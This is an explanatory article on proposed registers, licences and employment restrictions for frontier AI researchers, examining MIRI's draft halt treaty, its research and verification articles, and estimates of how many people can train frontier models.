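# Registries, licensing and employment restrictions for AI researchers

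## Why anyone would control researchers as well as chips

Registers, licences and employment restrictions for AI researchers would let one or more governments keep track of the people able to build the most capable AI systems and limit what they may do with their skills. They are proposed mainly in plans to halt or centralise work on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such plans usually start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make and which inspectors can find and count. People are harder to count and can object, but some authors want to control researchers too, because chips are only part of what makes AI better.

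### Compute, data and algorithms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) follows a common account in which compute, data and algorithms are the main drivers of AI progress. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Data is the text, code and other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's internal design, the rule that adjusts it after each batch of data, and the way engineers divide the work among chips. Developers can buy compute, but data and algorithms depend much more on what researchers know and try.

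A halt agreement (an international agreement that stops or caps frontier AI development) would typically limit the number of operations in any one training run. But a fixed number of operations yields more capability each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets per operation, grows about threefold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of C operations does what C × gᵗ operations would do with today's methods.

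*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leave runs below 10²² unmonitored. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, they would close that hundredfold gap in about 4.2 years, and an unmonitored run could then match the largest run the treaty allows today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

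The figure of three is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the yearly gain at about five times, based on Meta's LLaMA models, with a 95% confidence interval from two to ten. Across that interval, the 4.2 years could become anything from two years to about six and a half. The same calculation with LLaMA 2 gives four times, with an interval that extends down to one, which would mean no gain. Progress can also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most leading models now use. Progress under a ceiling might therefore be flat for several years and then jump, and whoever produces the jump may not yet be on any register.

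Chip controls seem able to stop only part of AI research. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that around half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s (a standard AI chip) provide. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small, so chip controls would plausibly miss a capable person testing an idea on eight chips. However, practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to build frontier models eventually needs larger tests, which are easier to detect. It is not publicly known how tightly computing power limits this research.

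### The stages of a frontier training run

That person matters less if somebody else could do most of the job from a written description. The rest of the job takes tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and struggle to put in writing. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing at work, quotes the scholar Michael Polanyi on this: "we can know more than we can tell". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the idea to AI laboratories, where certain researchers and engineers hold information that is often very helpful, and sometimes necessary, for training advanced models.

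The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how most leading models are developed, so the best descriptions come from teams that publish nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their makers also released the data, code and training logs. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, describes how it trained a much smaller one, SmolLM3. Neither team was working at the very frontier, where the skills may differ somewhat.

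Work on a model starts with data preparation. Developers gather trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. The software for this can go into a public repository. Choosing the proportions takes judgement, and published advice can mislead. Hugging Face tried a mixture with 25% code, as earlier research recommended, but scores on English tests dropped, and it settled on 10%.

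Because a full training run costs so much, teams settle most choices beforehand by training small models, or training briefly, and changing one thing at a time. The *K2-Horizon* team fitted a rule across model sizes for the learning rate, which governs how far each update moves the model, and chose their data mixture using predicted benchmark scores for the full-sized run. Rules like these can be written on a page, but it is much harder to write down the judgment needed to tell which experiments deserve the compute and which small gains will disappear in a large model.

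The next stage is large-scale pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. At the frontier, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide them. For the biggest *K2-Horizon* model, they split each layer across the eight chips of a server and spread the pieces further over all the other servers. This work requires engineers who understand both distributed computing and the learning process. The code is public, but keeping a training run working for a month takes experience.

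In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, perhaps in a software sandbox or with a simulated user. A checker scores the outcome, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. The algorithms are published, but Hugging Face warns that they are notoriously tricky to implement and that a tiny mistake can waste days of compute. Training recipes also transfer poorly between models. When the *K2-Horizon* team applied their mathematics recipe to their smallest model, its outputs lost their variety, and the team had to alternate mathematics with coding.

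Evaluation accompanies all of this work. Many benchmarks are public, and running them takes care more than genius. But Hugging Face's engineers discovered by chatting with their model that a bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from its training data. They recommend chatting with models to find quirks that scores miss.

### When a large run becomes unstable

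Tacit skill is easiest to see in pre-training. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, which should fall smoothly but sometimes jumps. Near step 199,555 in the training of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18.

The team had automated the first response to a loss spike. Their software saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, and a monitor checked the loss every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row, with at least one above 1.2, the monitor rewound the run to a recent copy. Anyone can reuse that rule, but it was not enough here. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. The spikes there stopped only after a much longer rewind, to step 196,000. The run then had trouble near step 200,520, where it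 restarted from one saved copy more than forty times.

Teams have made different judgements about when to step in and how far to go back. For its previous model, the same group rewound only for what *K2-V2* (2025) calls "wide, malignant spikes". Google's engineers met roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the offending data, according to *COPUS* (2026). The engineers of another large model, OPT, lowered the learning rate. At DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, engineers training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model found that rewinding only postponed the next spike. They traced the spikes to extreme values in one part of the network and found two remedies, one of which clamps certain values between −10 and 10. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes both in enough detail to copy but acknowledges that why they work remains an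 open question. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), such remedies often stabilise a run without identifying what caused the spikes.

Readers of these papers learn the remedies, but not how to guess where to look for a problem. Shortly after Hugging Face began training SmolLM3, the loss curve turned noisy. This reminded the team of a bug from years before, in which their code had shuffled documents but not the sequences inside each batch. They checked and found a similar one. A worse fault appeared after a trillion tokens. The loss looked fine, but the new model was scoring below an older one little more than half its size. The team ruled out other causes and traced the gap to chips that shared a model and had all started from the same random seed. They fixed it within a day and restarted the run. They would have had little reason to suspect a fault without the older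 model's records.

Tacit knowledge of this sort eventually gets written down. Both stories are now in print, and a newcomer can read in an hour what the team took years to learn. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) claims that language models can extract know-how from experts' behaviour and pass it to novices. If that carries over to training runs, the knowledge will spread faster. Hugging Face reckons that two or three people with enough compute could probably now pre-train a model like Llama 3.

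Frontier AI development keeps requiring new skills that few people have. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software stack as GPT-4, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whose remark appears in *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn Lockwood's website. The skills that stay scarce are those needed for the newest models, so a list of the people who have them would go out of date quickly.

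### Four instruments, and one that is different

A researcher register is an official list of people judged able to contribute to training frontier models. Officials can use it to decide whom to interview and to notice when someone on it disappears, but the register does not itself forbid anything.

An individual licence is permission that a named person must hold before doing specified AI work, so an authority can refuse or revoke it. An employment restriction limits whom a researcher may work for, and either the state or a contract can impose it. Two familiar contractual forms are the non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time, and garden leave, a paid notice period during which the departing employee may not start a new job. A travel restriction limits where a researcher may go. Its main form here is exit approval, a requirement to get official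 permission before travelling abroad.

All four measures apply to individuals, whereas the far more commonly proposed developer licence applies to a company, which must hold it before training or releasing specified models. Suppose an engineer leaves a licensed laboratory for a start-up in a state that has not joined the halt agreement. The developer licence gives regulators no way to respond, because the old employer has broken no rule and the new one is outside their jurisdiction. An up-to-date register would show officials that the engineer had left. Working abroad without an individual licence might be an offence, but it would be hard to punish from a distance. Garden leave would delay the start of the new job by some months, and exit approval could stop the engineer from leaving the country.

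### The case for and the case against

Supporters of controls on researchers first argue that there are few people to control. Scher thinks the number relevant to frontier development is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, which is small compared with other lists that governments keep. Many of these people are also easy to identify because they work for a few well-known companies.

Researchers also carry methods from one firm to the next. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, are often small pieces of knowledge that an engineer can take to a new job without stealing a file. Trade secret law does little to prevent this because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, it does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. The same paper links high turnover among top researchers to the rapid spread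 of know-how between organisations and countries. As long as AI research needs human experts as well as chips, tracking the experts also gives a government a second way to detect a secret project.

Opponents can argue from the same facts about skill, because people keep learning it and teaching it to others. Hugging Face describes training as a discipline learned by doing, and tells small, well-equipped teams that they will soon reach the top if they train a new model every two or three months. That may be exaggerated to encourage them, but if it is even partly right, next year's experts will include people whom no register lists today. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes tacit knowledge passing from experienced workers to novices, who then mentor the next cohort. Experts also pass on some of this knowledge in lectures. In *The Secrets to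 Training World-Class LLMs*, a lecture abstract on a CERN academy's site, Tunstall complains that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper, then offers to walk the audience through a training run from end to end. Capability can even spread without anyone changing jobs, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This helps followers catch up, though it cannot advance the frontier.

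Researchers can also leave, and a restriction may give them a reason to. This is usually called talent flight, and it could put the most capable researchers in places where an agreement does not bind them.

Controlling researchers also raises concerns about rights that controlling chips does not. It would restrict people because of what they know, before they had done anything wrong, and could limit their freedom to choose an employer or visit their parents. The controls would also be open to abuse. Scher, who catalogues ways to verify a research ban, warns that the dangers of building them without adequate safeguards include political repression, surveillance overreach and the suppression of legitimate research.

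He also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. A register of researchers would not include them. Monitoring these systems would provoke fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but software is trivial to copy and much harder to find.

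## What has been proposed

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, probably contains the most detailed plan for controlling what AI researchers do. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. MIRI published the draft in November 2025 as an example of such an agreement, according to its *Summary*. The United States and China would sign first, and other states would join later. The authors accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

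Two of the fifteen articles concern research. Article VIII defines the research that states must restrict, and Article IX sets out how they would check that nobody is doing it. Neither would create an individual licence, a non-compete clause or exit approval. Neither uses the word "register", but a state would probably need a list of names to carry out Article IX.

Both articles bind states rather than people. They would affect an engineer through the laws and agencies her government set up to comply, so two signatories could treat the same person quite differently.

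### What Article VIII would restrict

The November text covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations harder to detect. This includes better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. It also includes methods for spreading training across many sites where inspectors would not see it, or for keeping a run just under the treaty's limits. The draft also restricts research into making AI chips and designing better ones, so it would apply to chip engineers who have never trained a model. The authors suggest that states could save money by monitoring chip companies instead of their staff.

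A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort all this work into controlled and banned research. Each signatory would send it a representative. Controlled research could continue, but signatories would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research would have to stop throughout their territory. The draft leaves this sorting to the division, so readers cannot yet tell whether a particular project would be monitored or illegal.

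States would also have a duty not to assist, encourage or share banned research. The draft lists many ways of assisting: funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The list is long because people can split a project between countries. In the draft's example, a company in one state hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. Each state would have to stop its own part.

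Academics might notice this provision most. A professor could not take on a doctoral student to work on a banned topic, and a journal could not publish the results. It is less clear how the provision would apply to knowledge that is already public. If the division had banned some of the methods in a lecture like Tunstall's, which explains a whole training run, the lecture might count as sharing banned research, or it might be allowed as history.

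### What Article IX would mean for one engineer

Suppose an engineer worked on pre-training at a frontier laboratory for five years. When the agreement takes effect, she moves to a company that makes software for reading medical scans. Her new work is legal, but Article IX would still apply to her because it covers people who previously worked on restricted topics, however long ago, as well as those now working in adjacent areas.

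Under one proposal, each government would have to assign an agency to stay in touch with AI researchers. The stated purpose is to explain which research is restricted. However, the same agency would impose the penalties, so a researcher might hesitate to ask it whether an idea is allowed. The researcher could instead ask the Research Controls division, which would have to answer such queries.

The draft suggests that the division could also check on her directly through interviews. American and Chinese officials would conduct them, and her home state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. An American engineer might therefore face questions from Chinese officials about methods she had promised her old employer to keep secret. The draft leaves open whether she could refuse.

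Between interviews, officials could monitor her employment status. They would learn when she left the software company and perhaps who hired her next, but very little about what she did in the evenings. That matters because the authors worry about small efforts too. They think intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project but might miss a few people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary hardware.

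Auditors from the United States and China could also work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Her old employer would be an obvious candidate. The software company might be another if it trained its own large models.

Article IX would require officials to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. But under Article X, the agreement's technical body would pass everything it received to both Washington and Beijing, since neither government would trust an agreement it could not check for itself. If that included interview reports, each government would learn a good deal about who in the other country knows how to train frontier models and where they work. This would help any intelligence service that wanted to recruit or pressure those researchers.

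She might also break the rules by accident. For example, while speeding up her scan-reading model, she might find a technique that makes every kind of model much cheaper to train. Her government would have to provide a secure channel for reporting such discoveries, and would share her report with the Research Controls division. Article IX contains no promise of immunity for people who come forward, so some would probably keep quiet.

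### Penalties and protections

States would choose their own penalties, which would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. The authors cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which people could go to prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. In his later paper on verification, Scher thinks prison sentences are plausible here too. A note to the version of *Article IX* on a website about the dangers of superintelligence raises the idea of extending the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth".

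Scher expects a criminal ban to cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and he does not derive it from data. It also doesn't account for differences in ability. If the people who carried on included a few dozen of the best engineers, 1% of the effort could produce more than 1% of the earlier progress.

The draft would also give researchers some protection. Article X covers anyone who reports a suspected violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. States could not let employers dismiss or blacklist a whistleblower, and could not cancel her visa or restrict her movements. A non-disclosure agreement could not stop her from reporting. Signatories would have to offer her asylum and safe travel if she needed to leave. These rights are fairly strong on paper, but they would not help a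 researcher who objected to being watched and had no violation to report.

### Employment status, or whereabouts as well?

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the agreement, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would allow officials to monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", while the November text covers only employment status. The two versions differ in several other ways that would matter to researchers.

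| | Website version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricts any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Restricts those that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut compute |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research into it | Restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
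| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in Article VIII | Permits and encourages them |
| Who interviews researchers | A new international agency | The United States and China |
| What officials monitor | Employment status and whereabouts | Employment status |
| Who can change the definition | Agency staff propose changes and a council of 15 states votes | Technical staff make changes and a council, at first the US and China, can veto them |

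The website version is undated but is probably the older of the two. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, while the November text gives that role to a Coalition Technical Body. The November text still refers once to "an International Superintelligence Agency", which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. If the website version is older, the authors removed "whereabouts" and narrowed the research restrictions when they revised the text. The website still had the older wording in June 2026. The conference version by Scher and colleagues, published in July 2026, omits the articles and refers readers to the full paper, so it does not change the November wording.

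The missing word matters most when somebody leaves the country. Suppose the engineer resigns from the software company and flies to a non-participating state. Officials who monitor only her employment status would see that she had left her job, just as they would if she had retired. If they also monitored her whereabouts, they would know that she had gone abroad and might know where, but they would need travel records or something more intrusive for thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

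The revision protects researchers less than it may seem to. Both versions present their lists as examples of what the checks "could include", and both let officials develop others. The Research Controls division could therefore add location tracking later without anyone amending the treaty.

The 2025 agreement was supposed to rely on measures that were not invasive, but Scher has since considered much closer monitoring. He thinks an agreement would likely require high-risk individuals to declare themselves to the authorities and accept checks on their work. These are people who are relatively likely to do important forbidden research, because they have the expertise or because their legal work resembles it. This requirement to declare is the closest the MIRI proposals come to a register of researchers. The checks he lists include monitoring software on work devices, lie detection and sting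 operations, though he cautions that some of his ideas may prove undesirable.

### Who decides what is forbidden?

An obvious objection to Article VIII is that it leaves the hardest question to a committee. The Research Controls division would decide what counts as restricted research and which part of it to ban, and could change both decisions later. Companies and governments that were losing money or influence would press the division to loosen the rules. It might give in while appearing to have set sensible limits, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. It could also forbid harmless work.

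The proposal's answer is that the boundary has to be adjustable because the field changes quickly. Researchers, companies and states could ask the division to clarify or change a rule, and the signatories would review the whole agreement every three years. The proposal also points out that the United States has long had officials who make this kind of decision about nuclear secrets. Under the 1946 Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless the government decides otherwise. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing what it claimed was the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

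They also reply that most AI work would be exempt. The November text allows research on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial automation, if it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. This exemption would cover many people, and it addresses the concern that a research ban would shut down useful science.

The problem is that work on specific applications can produce general advances. The transformer is the kind of discovery Scher and colleagues want to prevent. They cite an estimate that it cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. But the Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were working on machine translation, which an official at the time could easily have classed as a specific application.

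A stricter test might help. The division could make researchers name the task they want to solve and reject anything too broad, but the inventors of the transformer would have passed. It could instead ban any system that works well when copied unchanged into another field. The transformer would have failed that test, but only after somebody had tried it elsewhere, when the discovery had already been made and perhaps published. The division could also require evidence that a system depends on specialist knowledge, for example by removing that knowledge and checking that performance collapses. Researchers could do this for some systems, but it would be a strange burden on every laboratory that uses machine learning.

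The November text could miss small improvements that add up, because it restricts new training methods only if they bring a significant or dramatic gain. Suppose researchers publish 23 improvements in a year, each of which makes training 5% more efficient. None of them is dramatic, but if the gains multiply, they make training about three times as efficient (1.05²³ ≈ 3.07), which is a year of progress at the rate the authors assume. The website version would cover all 23. It would also cover an engineer's work to make a chatbot slightly cheaper to run, since it restricts gains in the efficiency of "development, deployment, or use".

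The authors can choose a narrow rule that lets steady progress through or a broad one that affects much of the software industry. They have not yet settled where to draw the line, and Scher leaves the question outside the scope of his 2026 paper. Until someone answers it, nobody can say who would belong on a register. The authors' headcounts range from a few hundred people critical to frontier models to tens of millions with some technical knowledge of AI. Article IX also covers everyone in "adjacent areas", a group that would grow as the definition broadened.

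Prison sentences are also awkward to combine with a definition that can change. In the website draft, the head of the agency could change the boundary of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless the council approved it for longer. A project could therefore be legal one day and restricted the next, and a fair criminal law would at least need to give the researchers time to stop. Someone who disagreed with the decision could ask the division to reconsider, but only states could use the agreement's formal dispute procedure.

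### The authors' answer on political abuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with very little public oversight. A halt would prevent that concentration of power. They also note that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, and suggest limiting the new powers through narrow rules, international control and transparency.

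This argument depends heavily on how likely one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept a lot of monitoring to avoid it, while someone who doubts it will see new police powers with little benefit. Even for those who share the authors' fears, the comparison shows only that a halt with tracking is better than no halt, not how much tracking a halt needs. The authors' decision to drop "whereabouts" suggests they think a halt can work with somewhat less tracking.

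### Plans that act on companies, states or projects

Governments could also try to control AI development without tracking individuals. Scher and colleagues mention two such approaches among the alternatives to their own: licensing AI development and running a single joint project for the whole world.

The 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, takes the second approach. One international institution would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban that work everywhere else. Anyone who wanted to build frontier models would have only one lawful employer in the world, even though the proposal does not require a list of researchers. A researcher who was turned down by the consortium, or who fell out with a manager there, would have to change fields.

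Another proposal from 2023 is a treaty that would set a global cap on the computing power used to train a model. The cap would bind states, which would then control companies and chips. A researcher could still look for more efficient methods as long as her experiments stayed below the cap, a gap that Article VIII tries to close. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed developer licences, or something close to them, for AI developers and the operators of large computing facilities.

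An individual licence modelled on medicine would bar an engineer who lost it from licensed work for any employer in the country, just as a doctor who loses her licence cannot simply move to another hospital. Even Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a research ban does not include such a licence. His nearest equivalent is a rule that high-risk researchers must submit their plans for review before they begin. Officials would then judge the project rather than the researcher, who could submit a different one if the first was rejected.

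MIRI may have left out individual licences because a licence lets qualified people do dangerous work, and MIRI wants most of that work to stop. Licences would make more sense in a system that allowed frontier development to continue under supervision, or for the controlled research that a halt would still permit.

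## How many people can train a frontier model

Estimates of how many people matter to frontier AI range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions, mostly because they define the group differently. The lowest figure covers people who could lead the training of a frontier model, and the highest covers anyone with basic technical knowledge of AI. A government that wanted to register researchers would have to choose a definition somewhere between these two.

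The estimates are also less independent than they look, because nearly all of them come from a paragraph and four footnotes in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who took their lowest number from a podcast.

### "Sub-150"

The podcast guest was David Luan, who was speaking on *Decoder*, from the technology site The Verge. He then ran Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do). Luan had led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to mid-2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then the team at Google that trained PaLM. He had therefore hired and managed people who could train frontier models at two leading companies.

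In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), Heath asked Luan how many people could conceive and carry out the entire training of a frontier model. Luan said it depended on how generous one wanted to be. He would trust "probably sub-150" people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a project that already had a critical mass of the first group, for a total of probably under 1,000.

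Scher and colleagues quote only the first number, 150, to support the claim that the group critical to frontier development is commonly believed to number in the hundreds. If the second group counts too, Luan's figure is about 650, which fits "hundreds" better.

Luan did not name the people on his list or explain his method. He was also talking about trust, which is not quite the same as ability. An employer about to spend a fortune on chips will trust people who have already done the job, and few have had the chance. Luan explained why in the same interview. He would rather have ten of the best people than a hundred average ones, because the work is hard to divide. In ordinary software, a manager can ask one person to build the save button and another to build the cloud storage. In a frontier model, the choices one engineer makes in pre-training affect what another can do in reinforcement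 learning, sometimes unpredictably, because everybody is working on the same set of numbers.

If each laboratory gives only a handful of people the final say, only those people can build a record of running large projects. A talented deputy without that record might not make Luan's list, but a government starting a secret project might still be happy to hire the deputy. A register based on Luan's standard would therefore probably be too short.

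A register could keep track of about 93% of the 150 people in this inner group and still lose track of ten, enough to form the kind of small team Luan recommends. But Luan describes a frontier laboratory as a factory that keeps turning out better models, and ten people who left would leave most of the factory's software and infrastructure behind.

The number also depends on how recent the model has to be. Far more people could probably reproduce an older frontier model than could train the next one, as Hugging Face's estimate of two or three people for a model like Llama 3 suggests.

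### What high pay shows

The market for these researchers seems to support Luan's view that they are scarce. Adept, a start-up he co-founded after leaving Google, had raised $450 million, a very large sum at the time. When Heath joked that this was now the price of one researcher, Luan laughed and agreed. He then seriously defended the prices as "totally rational", and the only reason he gave was that so few people had the experience.

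Companies have also used unusual deals to hire whole teams. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reports that Amazon hired Luan, four other co-founders and an unspecified number of their colleagues from Adept, and licensed the start-up's technology. Adept carried on with its remaining employees. Heath calls this a "reverse acquihire" and counts Google's deal with Windsurf and Meta's with Scale AI as later examples. Companies would have less reason to make such deals if they could easily assemble these teams from job applicants. However, GeekWire notes that these deals avoid triggering formal merger reviews, so competition law may explain their structure as much as a shortage of engineers does.

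High pay is a poor guide to the number of skilled people because pay also depends on how much compute they will use. Luan expected the remaining research problems to need clusters costing tens of billions of dollars. If an engineer helps a company get 1% more out of a $10 billion cluster, her work is worth about $100 million. If the company doubled the size of the cluster, it would have reason to offer her more, even if the number of people with her skills had also doubled.

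Luan also thought the next couple of years would settle much of the competition between laboratories, so a company that needed experts did not have time to train them. But he said that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. The prices paid in 2025 are therefore good evidence of a shortage that year, but weak evidence that the number of capable people is fixed. Luan expected that number to grow, though he thought the number of places on the best-funded projects would stay somewhat capped.

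Luan also had an interest in giving a low number, because he had sold investors, and then Amazon, on the value of a small expert team. Someone in his position is unlikely to say that thousands of people could do the job, though his estimate may still be right.

### Counting the names on technical reports

A less personal method is to count the people whom developers credit. Scher and colleagues did this for six models and found 2,708 contributors: 470 to OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 to Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 to Meta's Llama 3, 199 to DeepSeek-V3, 177 to Alibaba's Qwen3, and 168 to Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They raised the estimate to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count, and other companies may also have enough talent to train a frontier model.

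They do not explain why they chose 5,000 rather than 4,000 or 8,000. The six lists average 451 names. If Anthropic and xAI each had a list of that length, the total would be about 3,600, which would leave room for three more lists of the same length. If both had lists as long as Google's, the total would reach 5,000 without any other companies. The figure of 5,000 is plausible, but nearly half of it is a guess.

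The lists are also hard to compare. Google's is almost seven times as long as Moonshot's and makes up 42% of the total. Google may need more people to train a model, or it may give credit more generously. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so the total partly reflects how the companies give credit. The lists come from different dates too. Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so someone who moved from Google to OpenAI in between could be counted twice.

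Some people on these contributor lists did not train the model in any ordinary sense. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) credits Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a contributor to Google's latest open models, but he is unlikely to have worked on the training directly. *DeepSeek-V4* is more helpful for counting the people who did, because it lists research and engineering staff under their own heading.

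### What the lists of 2026 add

Several technical reports from 2026 list core contributors separately from everyone else. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, names 48 core contributors. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related model that also handles images, names 28 core contributors and 59 others. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Alibaba model that works with text, sound and video, names 38 core contributors. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), from the South Korean company SK Telecom, has the smallest core group of the four, with 25 people, and names 35 other contributors.

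These core groups are small enough to make Luan's figure more believable. If each of the six developers in the treaty's count had a core of 25 to 48 people, the total would be 150 to 288. The comparison is rough because the core groups come from Chinese and Korean companies, and those at American companies may be larger. "Core" could also mean the people who worked hardest on this model, who are not necessarily the people who could run the next one.

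The new reports also add names to the longer count, since SK Telecom, Zhipu and StepFun, another Chinese developer, were not among the original six. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 90 contributors to StepFun's model. Together the three companies add well over 200 people to the 2,708. Whether to count them depends on how close to the frontier a company has to be. An official worried about the next record-breaking model might leave them out, but one worried that a capable team could catch up during a halt would probably include them.

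Adding the lists together would overcount people, because the lists overlap. At least five of the 48 core names on *GLM-5* appear again on *GLM-5V-Turbo*, which came out two months later. Names are also hard to match. A Xinyu Zhang is a core contributor at Alibaba and a contributor at Zhipu, which could be one person who changed jobs or two people with a common name. Zhipu prints the Chinese characters for one contributor, Shuang Li, presumably to avoid this confusion. Officials with access to passport numbers would find it easier to tell people apart than someone working only from the published lists.

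Some contributors later leave. Cheon and colleagues put a star beside anyone whose affiliation had changed since the work, and ten of their 60 contributors have one, including four of the 25 in the core. DeepSeek marks departed staff in the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* has at least nine stars, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from a few months later, adds stars to two more people. These researchers still have the skills, so a count of who can train a model should include them and not just a company's current staff.

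DeepSeek's later report credits more people than its earlier one. Between Anyi Xu and Hui Zeng, in alphabetical order by first name, the earlier report lists 50 authors and the later one 83. Some of the added authors may be new recruits. Others may be specialists whom DeepSeek already employed but did not need for a text model, since the later model was trained on images from the start.

The lists also omit everyone at companies that publish nothing, and they can miss engineers who keep the data centres running or are already working on the next model. A company might also leave out names to make recruiters' work harder. These omissions lower the count while padding raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The method gives decent support for a figure in the thousands, but it cannot show whether the number is 3,000 or 8,000. If Luan is right, at least four-fifths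 of a group of 5,000 would fall outside even his wider circle, so most people on the lists have probably contributed to a frontier model but could not lead the training of one.

### Conferences, chip companies and everyone else

Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. They do not say how they got this number or whether someone who goes to two conferences counts twice. Many attendees are students, or work on narrow problems such as reading medical scans. Some of the most experienced engineers at secretive companies have little reason to go, since they can't present their work. The figure is a better guide to the size of the research community than to the number of people who could train a frontier model today.

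Their next figure, around a million, is for chip research, which takes different skills but is also covered by the treaty. The authors added up the employees of ten large hardware companies and got 896,000. Samsung, with 263,000, and Huawei, with 208,000, account for more than half of these. Both companies also make phones and many other products, and the count includes their accountants and sales staff. The authors acknowledge that the crucial chip researchers may number only a few thousand. Adding those few thousand to a register of 5,000 AI researchers would roughly double its length, while adding everyone at these companies would make it about 180 times as long.

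The paper's widest estimate, in the millions or tens of millions, covers people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The paper cites Hugging Face's 8 million users in April 2025 and the 4.8 million students who have taken a well-known online machine learning course by Andrew Ng, and also mentions the world's roughly 47 million professional software developers. A Hugging Face account shows very little about its owner's skills, and one person may well be counted in all three figures.

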